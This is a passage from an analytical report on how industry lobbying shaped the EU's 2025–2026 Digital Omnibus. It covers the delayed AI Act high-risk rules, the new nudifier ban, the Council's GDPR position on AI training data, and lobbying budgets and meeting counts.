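Matching texts show that the Commission and the companies agreed, but not why. The companies may have persuaded the Commission, or both may have been reacting to the same problem.

The delay to the high-risk rules addressed an obvious problem for both companies and governments. Companies were supposed to use technical standards to show that their systems complied, but the standards were late. Many countries had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Virkkunen had linked a postponement to the standards in June. In March 2026, the delay also gained support beyond industry, from the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. Some postponement would have been likely even with much less lobbying.

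Late standards do not explain why the Commission wanted to drop the requirement to register systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. Lower costs do not explain much either. The Commission estimated that the AI amendments would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from the change to staff training, up to €204 million from the delay and €2.5 million from easier rules for medium-sized companies. If the total uses the highest estimate for the delay, only about €250,000 remains for everything else, including registration.

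The Economic and Social Committee objected to leaving these decisions entirely to companies, and the EU's data protection authorities opposed deleting the registration duty. Of the changes, this deletion is the most likely to have resulted from lobbying, because it saves little, industry specifically requested it, and official bodies opposed it. But proving this would require internal drafts or correspondence. For the AI code of practice, the groups could compare successive drafts with companies' comments, whereas the January analysis compares requests with a single published proposal.

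The wider drive to simplify EU law had its own political backing. Draghi argued in his 2024 report on competitiveness that excessive regulation put European companies at a disadvantage. The Commission announced a digital package in its work programme for 2025, before CCIA Europe called for a pause. On 23 October 2025, national leaders asked the Commission to bring forward more simplification proposals, including digital ones.

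Some governments were ahead of the Commission on the AI Act as well. Helzer and Torres (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, who supported a stop-the-clock, wrote that Poland planned to propose one formally on 6 June 2025, almost three weeks before CCIA Europe's statement. The Czech Republic and Germany were also becoming more open to a pause. By November, France and Germany supported the Commission's plan, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. But industry lobbies governments too. Google had sent its proposals to the German government, and Dot Europe had written to the Danish government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2025. The governments' support therefore does not rule out industry influence, which may have reached the Commission through them.

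European companies made similar demands. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European firms asked for a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported. This makes it harder to attribute the delay to American companies in particular. It is a weaker objection to attributing the delay to lobbying in general, because the €151 million also includes spending by European companies such as Telefónica.

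The influence of American trade threats is harder to judge. The groups treat the threats as part of the same campaign, and US pressure may well have made the Commission more willing to compromise. But the Trump administration attacked the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act most harshly, and the omnibus left the main obligations of both in place. If tariffs had been the Commission's chief worry, those laws would have been the natural place for concessions. Campaigners reply that the Commission did make concessions on the two laws, by enforcing them slowly.

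The timing of the spending also complicates the argument about money. Companies spent most of the €151 million before 2025, but the public campaign for a stop-the-clock took shape only in the middle of that year, and the call for evidence on the omnibus opened in September. Most spending on these efforts would not appear in the register until 2026. The higher budgets of 2024 may still have mattered, since they paid for lobbyists, offices and contacts that companies could use when the Commission began drafting.

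## What happened to the rules and the budgets in 2026

Parliament and the Council rewrote parts of the AI omnibus, one half of the Digital Omnibus, before it became law in July 2026. The other half, the data omnibus, suffered setbacks in the spring, recovered in the autumn, and was still a proposal in mid-November.

### How the AI omnibus became law

The high-risk rules for sensitive uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, so any delay had to take effect before then. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March, and on 13 May the Council promised in writing to accept the text it had negotiated with Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, its press service reported. The Council followed on 29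 June. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Obligations | Start under the AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation that standards or other tools are available, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
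| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the same confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated output, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| The eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | No change | No change |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

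The high-risk rules therefore start 16 months late for sensitive uses and 12 months late for products. Under the Commission's proposal, they could have started sooner if the technical standards had been ready. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and fixed the start dates at the latest the Commission had allowed, which also lets companies plan for them.

For some systems the delay will last much longer. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, every later unit of the same model is exempt too. For example, a company that launches a program for sorting job applicants in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to comply from its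 first day. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

National governments also got an extra year, until August 2027, to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under supervision, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most transparency obligations, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) stresses that the new law does not suspend anything that already applied.

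### New bans and new powers

The most visible addition is a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission lists it as the ninth practice that the AI Act prohibits. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, such as apps that undress people in photographs. It also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with them and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the ban only if they produce the material on purpose.

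The law also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, impose fines and charge daily penalties until a company complies. For these systems, Google and Meta deal with one regulator in Brussels instead of authorities in 27 countries, which is convenient for them but could also lead to tougher enforcement. Enforcement will depend heavily on staffing, and under the law the Commission should give the office enough permanent experts.

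### What the industry got

The Commission proposed to end registration for systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. This part of its proposal most closely matched an industry request, but Parliament and the Council rejected it. The European Union regulation calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and removes only two items from the form that companies fill in. Lobbying may have produced the Commission's wording, but it did not get the change into law.

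Other requests were more successful. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council wanted permission to use sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and models. The final law allows this where "strictly necessary" and with the existing safeguards. It also weakens companies' duty to train their staff in AI, which the Commission had planned to end. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support their learning.

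Machinery makers benefited from a change that the Commission had not proposed. Parliament and the Council removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. DigitalEurope had said that its work on the omnibus mainly concerned sectors such as machinery and health technology, and the change fits that account better than the groups' description of a package written for Big Tech. Medical devices, toys and lifts remain under the AI Act, although the Commission may limit requirements that other laws already cover. The definition of "safety component" is also narrower, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will not make that product high-risk.

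The industry's largest demands failed. Meta had asked for a pause of the entire AI Act, and CCIA Europe wanted to postpone the obligations for general-purpose models. The chief executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted a two-year delay for both those models and high-risk systems. They got 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems and no delay for the models. Of the delays the industry sought, the one for high-risk systems had the most support outside the industry.

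### Too far or not far enough

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry considered the EU's changes too slow, while digital-rights groups thought they went too far. More than 130 civil society organisations and trade unions had called the Digital Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Their criticism covered the whole package, including the changes to the GDPR, and applies less well to the AI omnibus. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against seeing the new law as a broad pause.

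The critics' complaint about the delay is well founded. People screened by an AI system for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the AI Act's protection, and they may never get it if the system is an older one that stays unchanged. But companies that hoped for lighter obligations have gained little beyond the delay. Once the high-risk rules start, a developer of hiring software will face nearly the same requirements as under the 2024 act. The exceptions are mostly for machinery makers and for small and medium-sized companies, which get simpler paperwork and, in some cases, lower fines.

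### The data omnibus

The second half of the package had a more difficult start. Aura Salla, the former Meta lobbyist, became one of its rapporteurs, the members responsible for drafting Parliament's position. In February 2026, critics argued in *Call to withdraw Aura Sallas appointment as rapporteur of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that she should not keep the role because Meta had a special interest in the package.

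In the Council, where Cyprus chaired the negotiations until the end of June, a group of governments tried to remove some of the Commission's most far-reaching changes to data protection. Campaigners welcomed this, but business objected. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the omnibus had taken a step in completely the wrong direction.

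Ireland took over the Council presidency on 1 July. Most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU base there, and by October critics were asking whether Ireland could chair the talks fairly. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes a reception that Google gave in Brussels to mark the Irish presidency, with protesters across the street, and quotes an expert who saw "too much overlap" between the interests of Big Tech and the Irish government. In mid-October, Ireland held an invitation-only AI summit in Dublin. According to Carolan's *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (2026), at least three European Commissioners and four Irish ministers were due to attend, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent speaking slots.

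On 21 October, the week after the summit, the governments agreed on their position. Its most disputed part concerns personal data used for AI. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on "legitimate interest" normally has to weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's text would decide the outcome in advance in favour of any company that uses data "in the context of AI". On this reading, a platform could, without asking for consent, train a model on messages that someone wrote twenty years ago.

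The Council added references to people's right to object and to companies' duty to take protective measures. noyb replies that both already apply under the GDPR, so the references add no protection. That criticism is fair, but the right to object still matters because people could use it to try to keep their data out of a model. How well this would work depends on whether they find out in time that a company is using their data. noyb is campaigning in this dispute, and courts might read the text more narrowly than noyb does.

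The German news site Netzpolitik summarised the Council's position on the Digital Omnibus as more AI training and less data protection. On 17 November it reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have requested their own data to defend their rights at work, and the proposed exception for abusive requests could make this harder.

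The Council's position is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council must first agree on one text, as they did for the AI omnibus. In mid-November the GDPR changes were still at the planning stage. If the two sides have not reached a deal when Ireland's presidency ends on 31 December 2026, Lithuania will take over the talks for the governments.

### The groups' study of the data protection campaign

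A week after the Council's decision, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026, written with Bram Vranken), an account of how the governments had changed course. It opens with a previously unpublished email from March 2026, in which Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, told a Danish official he had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals under the Cypriot presidency, and asked whether there was time to discuss it.

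The email shows that Meta followed the negotiations closely and tried to intervene when they turned against it, but not that Denmark changed its position as a result. It is also evidence that Meta was losing at that point, despite having the industry's largest lobbying budget. Any explanation based on money has to account for both the Cypriot retreat and the Irish reversal.

Duffy attributes the reversal to Ireland and Germany. He writes that the final text restored many of the Commission's proposals, further weakened some remaining safeguards and contained many of Big Tech's main arguments. He notes that in September 2025 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, gave a speech in honour of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and promised to give AI "the training data it needs". The German government was therefore sympathetic well before Ruby wrote his email. It may have needed no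 persuading, or earlier lobbying, such as Google's, may have worked. Ireland also had its own reasons to favour companies that employ many people there.

### New figures on spending

The two groups also published a count of lobbying costs on 11 June 2026, five days before Parliament voted on the AI omnibus. It covers all industries but only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026) lists 173 of them, with combined costs of €381.75 million. Technology came first with €73 million, ahead of banking with €66.7 million, energy with €52 million, and chemicals and agriculture with €46.5 million, Pisonero Hernández reported.

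The €73 million is consistent with the €151 million of October 2025, because the earlier figure also includes hundreds of smaller spenders. The 173 organisations in the June study declare an average of €2.2 million. If the technology organisations among them also average that amount, there are about 33 of them. The other 700 of the 733 counted in October would then account for the remaining €78 million, or about €111,000 each, which is plausible for organisations below the €1 million threshold. The calculation is rough, because eight months separate the two counts and the groups may not have classified every company in the same way.

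Among these large spenders, technology's total was 9 per cent higher than in the groups' February 2025 ranking, while the total for all industries rose by 11 per cent, from €343 million. Technology's share stayed at about 19 per cent. Amazon's lobbying budget rose from €7 million in October 2025 to €9 million in June 2026, and Apple's rose from €7 million to €8 million. Meta's stayed in the top band, at €10 million or more.

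The groups' own comparison with the previous year shows a smaller increase across all industries. Hürriyet Daily News' *From potato chips to silicon chips* reports it as 7.8 per cent. That implies a 2025 total of about €354 million, compared with €343 million in the February ranking. The groups may have used a later version of the register.

Accounts differ on which year the June figures cover. *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) and *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (Eydlin, 2026) date the spending to 2025. *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (Pisonero Hernández and Daniel Freund, 2026), a summary by a member of the European Parliament, dates it to 2026. Because register entries cover the last closed financial year, most of the money was probably spent in 2025 and some in 2024.

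### The Financial Times count of meetings

In October 2026, the Financial Times counted lobbyists' meetings with members of Parliament and the Commission since the European election of June 2024. Google had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). Twenty-two of Google's meetings were about the Digital Omnibus. The newspaper called its figures estimates because it had found errors and gaps in the records and had to check them by hand.

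The environmental organisations WWF and Transport & Environment had more meetings than any of the three companies, with 431 and 410. Yet Andersen notes that such groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy. One reason may be that they had less access to the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament. Transport & Environment said that its members had become harder to see, while American companies met politicians from across the spectrum. Companies and trade associations together accounted for more than 63 per cent of meetings with registered organisations.

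A separate count by the Dutch trade publication Emerce covers only meetings with the Commission, from 2025 to September 2026. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, reported that American companies had 5.5 meetings per registered company and European ones 2.4. The American average falls to 1.6 times the European one if the count leaves out American groups registered at a European address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, so a few very large companies account for much of the American lead.
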